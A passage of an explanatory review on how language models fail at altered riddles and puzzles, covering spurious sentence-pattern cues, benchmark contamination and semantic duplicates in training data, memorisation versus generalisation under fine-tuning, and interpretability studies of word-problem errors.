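In the real riddle, "Monday" should count for far more than that, because a question whose answer is the horse named Sunday would contain "Monday" only by mistake. Expecting a trick at the start is reasonable. The error is to give the changed word too little weight, which an exponent *w* can represent:

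odds = 19 ÷ 100^*w*

With full weight (*w* = 1), the probability of a trick is 16%. With half weight (*w* = 0.5), the word counts as evidence of only 10 to 1, and the probability rises to 66%. It takes stronger evidence to override a more famous original. If the starting odds are 99 to 1, even full weight on evidence of 100 to 1 leaves the probability of a trick at about 50%. This fits the finding in *The Riddle Riddle* that models did worse on an altered riddle when they could recite the original more closely.

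### Sentence patterns as cues

A cue need not be a particular word or story. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied links between subjects and grammatical patterns. A pattern here is a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. It is spuriously linked to a subject, such as geography, when it is much more frequent in texts on that subject than in the training data as a whole:

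P(pattern | subject) ≫ P(pattern)

The study used five kinds of prompt to test whether a model relies on such a link. An *exact* prompt repeats the training wording, such as "Where is Paris located?" Three others keep its grammatical pattern but replace words, one with synonyms, one with antonyms and one with random words. A *paraphrase* keeps the meaning but changes the pattern.

They then trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to. Each type of fact had its own neutrally worded sentence pattern. Sentences about a country, for example, used the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" before the country's name. In the test, they put some facts into a pattern that belonged to another subject. The table gives accuracy for the largest model, which has 13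 billion parameters. The table's examples are variations on the Paris question, not the test sentences.

| Prompt | Example | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
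| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms when the pattern was familiar, so its answers depended little on what those words meant. With exact prompts, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points across the three model sizes when the pattern came from another subject, with the largest drop in the largest model. But the familiar pattern was not enough by itself, since random words brought accuracy down to between 13% and 24%, even though a model may still reply "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

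The neutral wording also makes the drop hard to interpret as a failure of understanding. Many things have an "association" with Paris, and during training the pattern was the main clue to which one the researchers wanted, so relying on it was sensible for that task. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a link, but not how often they learn one from ordinary text.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. They tested whether the models could tell if a text was positive or negative, using synonyms to reword instructions from a public training collection. GPT-4o scored 69% with patterns classed as familiar and 36% with the others. OLMo-2 7B fell from 85% to 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33%. The comparison is biased because they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A model that was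 merely sensitive to wording could therefore also show a drop. Of these models, only OLMo-2 had definitely been trained on the collection, and the study included no reasoning models.

### Rational inference or a failure to read?

If nearly all riddles in the training data need a trick, a model that looks for one in a new riddle may be making a sound inference. *The Riddle Riddle* raises this objection and replies that it makes no difference whether the inference is called sound, because the models still do not check whether the question in front of them needs a trick. That reply is right about the result but does not address a disagreement about the cause, which is unrepresentative training data if the inference is sound and the model's misuse of information it has if not.

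Experiments on small models support the view that memorising can be rational. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict draws from urns of coloured balls. One good strategy is to memorise the training urns, assume the current urn is one of them, and work out which. Another, more general strategy is to allow for any mixture of colours and rely mainly on the draws so far. The models' behaviour matched the memorising strategy when they were trained on few urns and the general strategy when they were trained on many. With an intermediate number of urns, their behaviour was closer to the general strategy early in training and later switched to memorising.

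A Bayesian formula that weighed each strategy's accuracy against its complexity predicted these changes almost perfectly. Memorising is the best strategy for the urns in the training data, even though it gives wrong estimates for a new one. An altered riddle is like a new urn that closely resembles an old one. But real training text isn't divided into a clear set of urns, so the analogy cannot show that a large model's errors are rational in the same sense.

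People also read what they expect. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that many people miss the mistake in a question about which comic strip features Snoopy, a black and white cat. Snoopy is a dog, and people are more likely to notice the mistake if the question calls him a mouse, which is less like a dog. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) examines sentences that sound acceptable but make no sense, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". How acceptable people found these sentences depended partly on how likely the speaker was to have meant a similar, sensible sentence. Reading an odd sentence as a sensible one is useful when most odd sentences are slips.

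Both people and models can get a problem wrong when one word is changed. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the expected answer is that it gets colder, but both people and models often got this wrong. People averaged 71% over all the problems, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so inattention does not explain the results.

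The argument against calling the error rational is that models use the evidence imperfectly. The letters of a coded message determine its solution, so a reader who used them properly would not need to rely on what sentences usually say. The prior affects the answer only because the model has misread some of the input. Similarly, a rational reader told to take the altered problems literally should have stopped treating the changes as mistakes, but in Yan and colleagues' tests this instruction closed little of the gap.

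Training on right answers also doesn't necessarily teach a model to weigh evidence well. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to recommend flights, which requires inferring something hidden from a few observations. The model fell short of ideal Bayesian inference when trained on the true answers, but came close when trained on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian calculation, which carry more information than a right answer alone.

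A model can even recognise that an answer is wrong and still give it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave 12 models suggested answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that gives 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. In separate trials, the models judged whether a suggestion was correct. On a set of logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong suggestions that they correctly rejected when asked to check them.

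These models gave their own initial beliefs too little weight. In arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. A model that sticks to an old riddle makes the opposite error, so the experiment does not explain template recall. It does show that a model can be able to make a check without acting on it.

The two sides are partly describing different steps. A model that expects a trick in a riddle is making a reasonable inference from its training data, but if it still gives the trick answer after "Sunday" has become "Monday", it has failed to use the question's wording. A model can know the riddles and avoid this failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite many of the Princeton riddles, yet it took most of the altered ones literally.

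## What do copies and near-copies of test problems in the training data teach?

Exact copies of a test problem can teach a model to reproduce the solution. Reworded copies can also make it better at other problems of the same form. But a model trained heavily on one form may ignore a condition that never varied in its training examples, and then fail when that condition changes.

### How test problems get past the filters

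Much pretraining text comes from the web, where people post, solve and discuss benchmark problems. Some developers also have models rephrase existing text for more training data, which deliberately creates semantic duplicates. As *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out, deleting the original questions leaves behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and model-generated examples, any of which can hint at the right answer.

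Most published filters look for matching text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test problem, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for matching stretches of 50 characters. Such filters miss the training-data solution to the list-flattening problem mentioned earlier, which comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. The task is to take a list that contains other lists and return all the items in one flat list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, removes items from the end of the top one, and reverses the result when the stack is empty. The program in the training data goes through the list in order and calls itself on any item that is also a list. The two programs have almost no wording in common for a filter to match.

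Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on semantic duplicates they had found in real training data. The duplicates were of problems from MBPP and from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13 matching words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
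| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The test is a little harsh because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered this data, probably removing some of the duplicates that are easiest to find. Companies may also use undisclosed methods. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, for example, mentions filtering by meaning but gives no details.

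### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

The duplicates came from the published training data of Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data for one version of the model. They used another model to convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test problem, they took 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. They then used a Gemini model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test problem, and a stronger Gemini model to recheck the pairs the first had accepted.

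The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, so a search that checked only the closest match would have missed most of the problems with duplicates. The researchers regard their figures as underestimates because they searched little of the pretraining text and the first judge missed some pairs that people had marked as duplicates.

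Counting every problem that has at least one duplicate also makes the result sensitive to false positives, because one mistaken match among hundreds is enough to add a problem to the count. In a check against human labels, the first judge labelled up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. Such errors matter little for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, but more for CodeForces, where the search found only a few duplicates per problem. The second judge should have caught some of these mistakes.

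The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but had the same algorithm. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns this into the task in the matching training example, which is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers. A model still has to find this conversion. Learning the technique from one problem and applying it to the other seems closer to ordinary study than to seeing the test in advance.

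The search also found exact duplicates. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles on which the developers had reported the model's score. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles probably caused the increase. The developers have since corrected the error.

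### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and *fine-tuned* (further trained) Olmo 3 7B on exact or semantic duplicates of the problems in one half. They then tested the model on the original problems from both halves, and on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more widely useful.

One of the three benchmarks was MuSR, which contains long murder mysteries with two suspects. Each story comes from a diagram of clues, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same clues.

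| Benchmark and training examples | Before | After, trained half | After, other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories from the same clues | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
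| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, different programs for the same tasks | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The model improved by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR. The fine-tuning data included no version of the mysteries in the second half, so the model must have learned something that applies to these mysteries in general, perhaps how to weigh each suspect's motive and opportunity. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, a gain that extends to the rest of a benchmark but not to related ones.

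It is less certain that the gain was shallow, because two of the three related benchmarks were poor tests of wider learning. MuSR was paired with a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would score about 24%. The model could have improved at easier mysteries without raising its score on such a hard test. ZebraLogic was paired with a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The best match was HumanEval, a programming benchmark paired with MBPP, where the semantic duplicates brought a wider gain of almost 12 points.

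The researchers also fine-tuned the model on non-duplicate training examples whose embeddings were closest to the test problems, but this gave no clear gain on any benchmark. MuSR scores stayed between 65% and 69%, MBPP rose by 2.4 points, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. A similar topic is therefore not enough by itself to produce a clear gain. For MuSR, however, even the closest examples were not much like the test mysteries, because the training data contained none of that kind. On the other half of MBPP, the model scored 48.8% after training on similar examples and 53.6% after training on semantic duplicates, a difference small enough to be chance.

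### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Half a benchmark is an unusually concentrated diet, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the rate at which duplicates occur in real data. About 40% of the 0.1% of training examples most similar to an MBPP problem were semantic duplicates of it:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 examples

They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of these with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four per mystery. A third run used exact copies instead of semantic duplicates. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

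| Model | Before | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points over the run without duplicates. The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable, because there was no difference after five passes and part of the final gap came from a decline in the run without duplicates.

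The duplication rate is realistic for each problem, but mysteries made up 5% of all the examples. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose simple programming tasks are very common, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of the mysteries. The experiment therefore shows how a realistic number of duplicates can affect a benchmark score, but not how much duplicates have raised MuSR scores in practice.

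### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* that a model can memorise problems and learn how to solve them at the same time. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight.

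Jacob's statement implies that Oliver is a knight. If Jacob is telling the truth, both are knights. If Jacob is lying, he is a knave and the two have different roles, so Oliver is still a knight. Oliver's statement that Jacob is a knave is therefore true. If one word is changed so that Oliver calls Jacob a knight, Oliver is still a knight for the same reason, but Jacob is now one too.

Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes such edits automatically. It changes either one detail or a whole statement, then looks for a version with exactly one solution, different from the original one. It can also keep the logic and change only the names, the order of the statements or the words for the two roles. They then calculated a memorisation score:

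score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the edit) ÷ all puzzles

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the edit, its score is 0.50. A model that reasons unreliably will also fail some edited puzzles, so the score means little without a comparison. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on sets of up to 1,000 puzzles, the scores were generally higher for those puzzles than for new ones. For training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5.

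The models' accuracy on new puzzles also rose, even when these had more or fewer people than the training puzzles. During training, the memorisation score increased while the solved puzzles became less likely to fail after an edit. Both can happen because the score is the share of training puzzles solved multiplied by the share of those that fail after an edit. Suppose, for example, that a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after an edit. Its score is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, and it solves 8% of the puzzles in both forms. Later it solves 95% and fails half of those after an edit. Its score has risen to 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, but it now solves 47.5% of the puzzles in both forms.

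Memorising answers cannot explain all of the improvement. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of the roughly 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, with answers but no reasoning, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, perhaps because it could learn from the roles that were still right. GPT-4o mini improved when at most half of the answers contained mistakes, but not when all of them did.

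The fine-tuned models failed almost completely when an edit swapped the two roles, so that knaves told the truth and knights lied. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models learned from ordinary text to associate knights with honesty. Every puzzle in the fine-tuning data had also stated that knights tell the truth, so the failure could come from either source.

### Adding a known number of copies

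Xie and colleagues could not control what was in their models' pretraining data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled it in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training models from scratch. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and their pretraining data included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions.

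Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, which then rose sharply at about 100. That is a lot of test data. One hundred copies of the test set contain about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion used to train the largest models. For the smallest models, the share is about 20%. But in almost all the models, even one copy raised the probability of the published solutions beyond what the researchers estimated that unlimited training on clean text could achieve.

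The models had learned the text of the problems and little else. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to those of models trained on no copies, which were 0.04% or lower. Even on the exact problems, recitation was easy to disrupt. A model produces a solution one token at a time, and choosing each token at random according to its probability adds a risk of error at every step. If each correct token has a probability of 99%, the chance of reciting 100 tokens correctly is 37%, and for 400 tokens it is 2%. When Schaeffer and colleagues chose tokens this way instead of always taking the most probable one, models trained on 1,000 copies became about 40 times less accurate.

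Further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made the test solutions more probable in models trained on fewer than 10 copies, but less probable in models trained on more. The second group seems to have forgotten some of the memorised text while learning to solve problems.

The main limitation is that these models were too small to solve MATH problems without training on copies of them. Altering a problem could remove the advantage of memorisation, but the scores had no room to fall below those of a model trained without copies. The experiment therefore cannot show whether copies harm a capable model's performance on altered problems. It also covers only one benchmark, with one model for each combination of size and number of copies.

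The smaller models learned nothing general from copies, while the larger models in the MuSR experiments scored better on new murder mysteries after training on exact duplicates. Size may explain the different results, since the MuSR models were at least 20 times as large. But they had also already completed pretraining and learned from worked solutions by a stronger model, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

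### When the same training helps and hurts

To show that near-copies can do harm, a study has to find that the same training raises a model's accuracy on one version of a task and lowers it on another. A low score on altered problems is not enough. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, found this pattern in a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24. In the fine-tuning examples, the jack, queen and king were each worth 10, and the model learned to play well under that rule. When the prompt said that they were worth 11, 12 and 13, accuracy fell from 11.5% before the training to 3.4% after it. In a navigation task, training with compass directions lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3% when the model had to answer with left and right.

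Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rules in both tasks, to 15.0% and 91.8%. But the difference between the two methods may depend on when training stops. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that accuracy under a changed rule peaked partway through supervised fine-tuning and then declined. Reinforcement learning restored the lost accuracy but barely improved on the earlier peak.

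A fall in accuracy could also mean that fine-tuning had damaged the model in some general way. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, which gives the clearest demonstration of both effects in one model. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training examples always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts used new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The models became good at the original version, but under the new names their success rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

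Lin and colleagues then kept the new instructions in the prompt but marked the answers by the old rule. The Sokoban models did almost as well as on the original version, so they were still playing competently by the old rule despite the new instructions. Llama 3.1 8B did the same in the card game, while Qwen2.5 7B partly adapted to the new card values.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the rule during training. Each Sokoban example now used randomly chosen words for the four moves, and the prompt explained them. The models then did much better with move names they had never seen, and did badly when scored by the old rule. They had previously ignored the instructions because the instructions never changed. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also supports the importance of varied data. It proves, for a simplified model, that fine-tuning generalises to new mixtures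 of methods if each method was common enough in the training data.

Copies of a famous riddle have the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' original training examples. The cowboy leaves on Sunday in every copy, so the copies don't teach a model to check the day. The comparison is indirect, though, because Lin and colleagues used many different problems under one fixed rule rather than near-copies of a single problem.

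In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of logic in the solution to each of 1,140 programming tasks and rewrote the task to match. They scored each model by multiplying the similarity of its new programs to the old solutions by the proportion of its accuracy that it lost on the rewritten tasks. A high score suggests that a model is reusing old solutions where they no longer work. Rewording the tasks without changing the logic reduced accuracy by about 5% on average, compared with 46% when the logic changed, so the new wording was not the main cause of the larger drop.

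Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on four-fifths of the original tasks raised the number it solved in the remaining fifth from 59 to 63 out of 228, and raised the index from 0.07 to 0.18. Reinforcement learning that rewarded working programs brought the number solved to 61 and the index to only 0.08. The 228 tasks were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model had not memorised their solutions during that stage. It may have become more likely to write such programs in familiar ways. But the index can rise just because the programs look more like the old solutions, so the increase does not prove that fine-tuning made the model solve fewer of the rewritten tasks.

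## What is known about the failure inside the model?

Researchers have traced several related failures to parts of a model, but no published study appears to trace how a model recalls a famous puzzle's solution when given an altered version. The nearest work covers word problems with an irrelevant clause, small models that memorised wrong answers, and leaked test problems.

### How researchers look inside

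A transformer processes text through a stack of *layers*. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80. At every token the model holds a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and each layer adds something to the list:

new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

*Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), the other part of a layer, works on each token separately.

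A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about a text from the model's activations, such as whether a question mentions ducks. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain that fact, although the model may not use it. The *logit lens* turns a middle layer's activations into a next-token prediction, as if that layer were the last.

*Activation patching* tests whether activations affect the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save some activations from the first run and insert them at the same place in the second run. If the model now completes the second prompt with "Paris", those activations were enough to change the answer.

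### Four stages of a word problem

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) argues that Llama 3.3 70B solves arithmetic word problems in four stages. An example of such a problem is "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day?"

| Stage | What the model holds for the duck-egg problem | Layer where the stage ends |
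| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripping the story | A quantity x comes in, y and z are used up, and the rest sells at u each | 22 |
| Planning the operations | (x − y − z) × u | 36 |
| Inserting the numbers | (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 | 40 |
| Computing | 18 | 80 |

To find the boundaries, the researchers read the activations just before the final answer on problems from the GSM-Symbolic templates. At layers 22 and 36, activations for problems from different templates became less similar, while those for versions of the same template remained as similar as before. At layer 40, activations for versions of the same template also began to differ, as expected when they start to reflect the different numbers in each version.

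Probes showed what had changed at three of the four layers. At layer 22, their accuracy at detecting story words such as "Janet" fell from 78% to 53%, which is about chance. At layer 40, their accuracy for the numbers rose from chance to 77%. Their accuracy for the final answer was still at chance at layer 40 but reached 93% at layer 80.

The plan is hard to probe for because it can take many equivalent forms. Qu and Gomes therefore set the boundary at layer 36 by patching between pairs of problems that differed by one operation. They replaced the activations for the whole question in the longer problem with those from the shorter one. Before layer 22 the patch had its full effect on the answer, but by layer 36 only 21% of the effect remained. By then, the model had apparently extracted the information for its plan from the question.

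In a second test, the researchers gave the model a worked solution that lacked the longer problem's extra step, and patched activations only at the last token of that solution. If the patched activations contained the shorter problem's plan, the model should treat the solution as finished. The patch had 8% of its possible effect at layer 30 and 88% at layer 36.

When two problems shared a plan and differed only in their numbers, patching the question still had 62% of its effect at layer 39, then 26% at layer 40. The timing was different for the plan, which is the best evidence that planning and inserting numbers are separate steps.

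The stages are not as cleanly separated as they appear in the table. On another benchmark, a probe could identify the operations with 90% accuracy at layer 22, before the planning stage. The similarity and probe results also come from problems that Llama solved without writing out any steps. It solved only 24% of problems that way, compared with 95% when it wrote out the steps. With written steps, the first boundary reappeared, but the later ones were less distinct because the steps already contained the numbers and the answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B went through the same sequence of stages at different depths.

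### How an irrelevant clause spoils the plan

Qu and Gomes then used the four stages to study distraction, as in the kiwi problem, where models wrongly subtracted five small kiwis. They added new irrelevant clauses to problems, which lowered Llama's accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0% when it wrote out its steps. Neutral clauses of the same length and with the same numbers lowered it only to 89.8%.

Researchers took 346 pairs in which the model solved the neutral version and failed the distracting one, and patched the question's activations from the neutral version into the distracting one. Patching restored the right answer's probability almost completely up to layer 22, but hardly at all by layer 36. The failure therefore arises while the model is planning. If the distracting clause had confused the model about which numbers to insert, patching should have kept working until about layer 40, as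 it did for numbers.

The researchers next looked for the attention heads responsible. In each wrong solution, they found the first sentence that used the irrelevant number, then measured whether each head, by drawing on the irrelevant clause, made the opening of that sentence more or less probable. In layers 23 to 36, 163 heads made it more probable and 134 made it less probable. The researchers switched these heads off on problems Llama normally solved, and doubled their output on distracting problems it had got wrong.

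| Heads changed | Right after switching them off, on problems normally solved | Right after doubling them, on distracting problems previously failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 134 that worked against the distraction | 47% | 51% |
| 163 that worked towards it | 6% | 33% |
| All 297 | 2% | 45% |
| Random heads from other layers | 98% | 19% |

The 51% in the last column, which Qu and Gomes report as a recovered share of 0.51, is the share of previously failed distracting problems that Llama then solved. Doubling random heads recovered 19%, so about 32 percentage points depend on which heads the researchers chose. The 51% excludes distracting problems that Llama had already solved, and the same change might make it fail some of those.

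Doubling the heads that worked towards the distraction also helped, and switching them off ruined performance on ordinary problems, so the two groups can't simply be labelled good and bad. A head's direct effect on one word is only part of what it does over a whole solution.

Llama's mistakes give better evidence that these heads do the planning. In one problem, fog takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city 42 miles across, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads turned off, Llama planned the solution correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads turned off, it answered 398. Two people labelled 60 wrong solutions from each condition without knowing which heads were off. They classed 91% as planning failures when the planning heads were off, and 10% when random heads were off.

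Distraction and template recall are different errors, but a solution template is a stored plan, so the result suggests where to look for template recall.

An error may have a clear location in one model and be spread across many layers in another. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed only the names or the number format in school mathematics problems, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". For 60 failures from each of three models, they patched in activations from the version that the model had solved. Patching a single layer corrected 43 of the 60 failures in Llama 3 8B, 3 in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen 2.5 7B. Even in Llama, attempts at a lasting repair fixed at most 12% of failures.

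### Exceptions on top of a calculation

A model that has memorised an answer might look it up in a kind of internal table instead of calculating it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tested this idea by training small transformers from scratch on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. The models could fit those examples only by memorising them.

One task was four-digit addition, where a wrong example might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. The other task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, so the correct answer is Helen. For this task, 5% of the training answers named a random person instead of the correct one.

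The models first learned the general rule. Early in training, the addition model gave the right answer to almost all of the wrongly labelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still solved new sums almost perfectly.

The addition model still did the calculation for sums it had memorised with wrong labels. Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first digit of the answer. One layer before the end of the model, it gave the correct digit for about 50% of these sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

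The researchers then tested whether the memorised answers depended on this calculation by removing the information that identified Drew from the activations. The model became much less likely to give the memorised name, which would not be expected if it had stored a direct link from the question about Adam to the wrong name. The removal reduced correct answers to new questions even more.

Switching off attention heads gave a similar result. In the addition model, the heads that read the first digit of each number were vital for new sums but less important for memorised ones. Switching off the heads that read the second digits harmed memorised sums about as much as switching off the first-digit heads did, but had little effect on new sums. The memorised answers seemed to depend on many parts of the input, each contributing a little, whereas a look-up table should fail whenever part of its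 key is missing.

The exceptions were small adjustments to the activity of single neurons. One neuron was active for sums in certain ranges, including 3536 + 4028 = 7564. After the model memorised 6108 as the answer to that sum, the neuron's activation for it fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its broader pattern stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the MLP activations from before memorisation, the wrong answers largely disappeared and new sums were unaffected.

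If a large model stores "no" for the chameleon puzzle in this way, it may still calculate the right answer to an altered version before the stored answer replaces it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) offers some support from two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When the researchers patched activations from a failed written solution into a new attempt, the model often produced the right answer.

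But the wrong sums differ from famous puzzles because each was an isolated exception that did not affect other sums. In a template recall error, a model applies a stored answer to another problem that it does not fit. The addition model also had only four layers and no earlier training on ordinary text.

### Do recall and reasoning have separate places?

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, looked for layers, heads and neurons that were more active in either recall or reasoning tasks. Disabling the recall parts lowered accuracy by 15% on factual recall and about 2% on reasoning. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered accuracy by 14% on reasoning and about 3% on recall.

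These results are weak evidence for a general division between recall and reasoning layers. The study used 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. The abstract mentions three model families, but the methods section describes only Qwen 2.5 7B, and the conclusion lists the other families as future work. The abstract also places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 19 and 25 favoured recall.

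Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning, such as sums, and subtracted the average for questions that need memory, such as capital cities. The difference, which is a direction in the activations rather than a set of layers, separated the two kinds of question in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding it to the activations improved answers to reasoning questions. But sums and capital cities are different kinds of question, while a riddle and its altered version look almost the same. Nobody has shown that this measure can be used to tell whether a model is recalling or reasoning when it answers such riddles.

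In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of three layers' weights in OLMo 2 7B that mattered least across a broad sample of text, on the theory that these parts serve only a few memorised passages. The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model recited fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on logical reasoning but only 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one problem it wrote the same steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Reciting text therefore seems largely separable from logical reasoning, but not from arithmetic.

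### The missing study

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to tracing a stored solution, in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had probably memorised problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Its score rose even when reinforcement learning rewarded random or incorrect answers, apparently because the training made it retrieve more of what it had memorised. When they restored the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before this training, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on problems they classed as leaked, but did not change on a benchmark without leaked problems.

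The leaked problems were supposed to be ones the model had failed before this training, but the paper also reports that the original model solved 78% of them, so the classification is uncertain. More importantly, these were original problems, for which the memorised answer was correct, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a memorised answer conflicts with the question.

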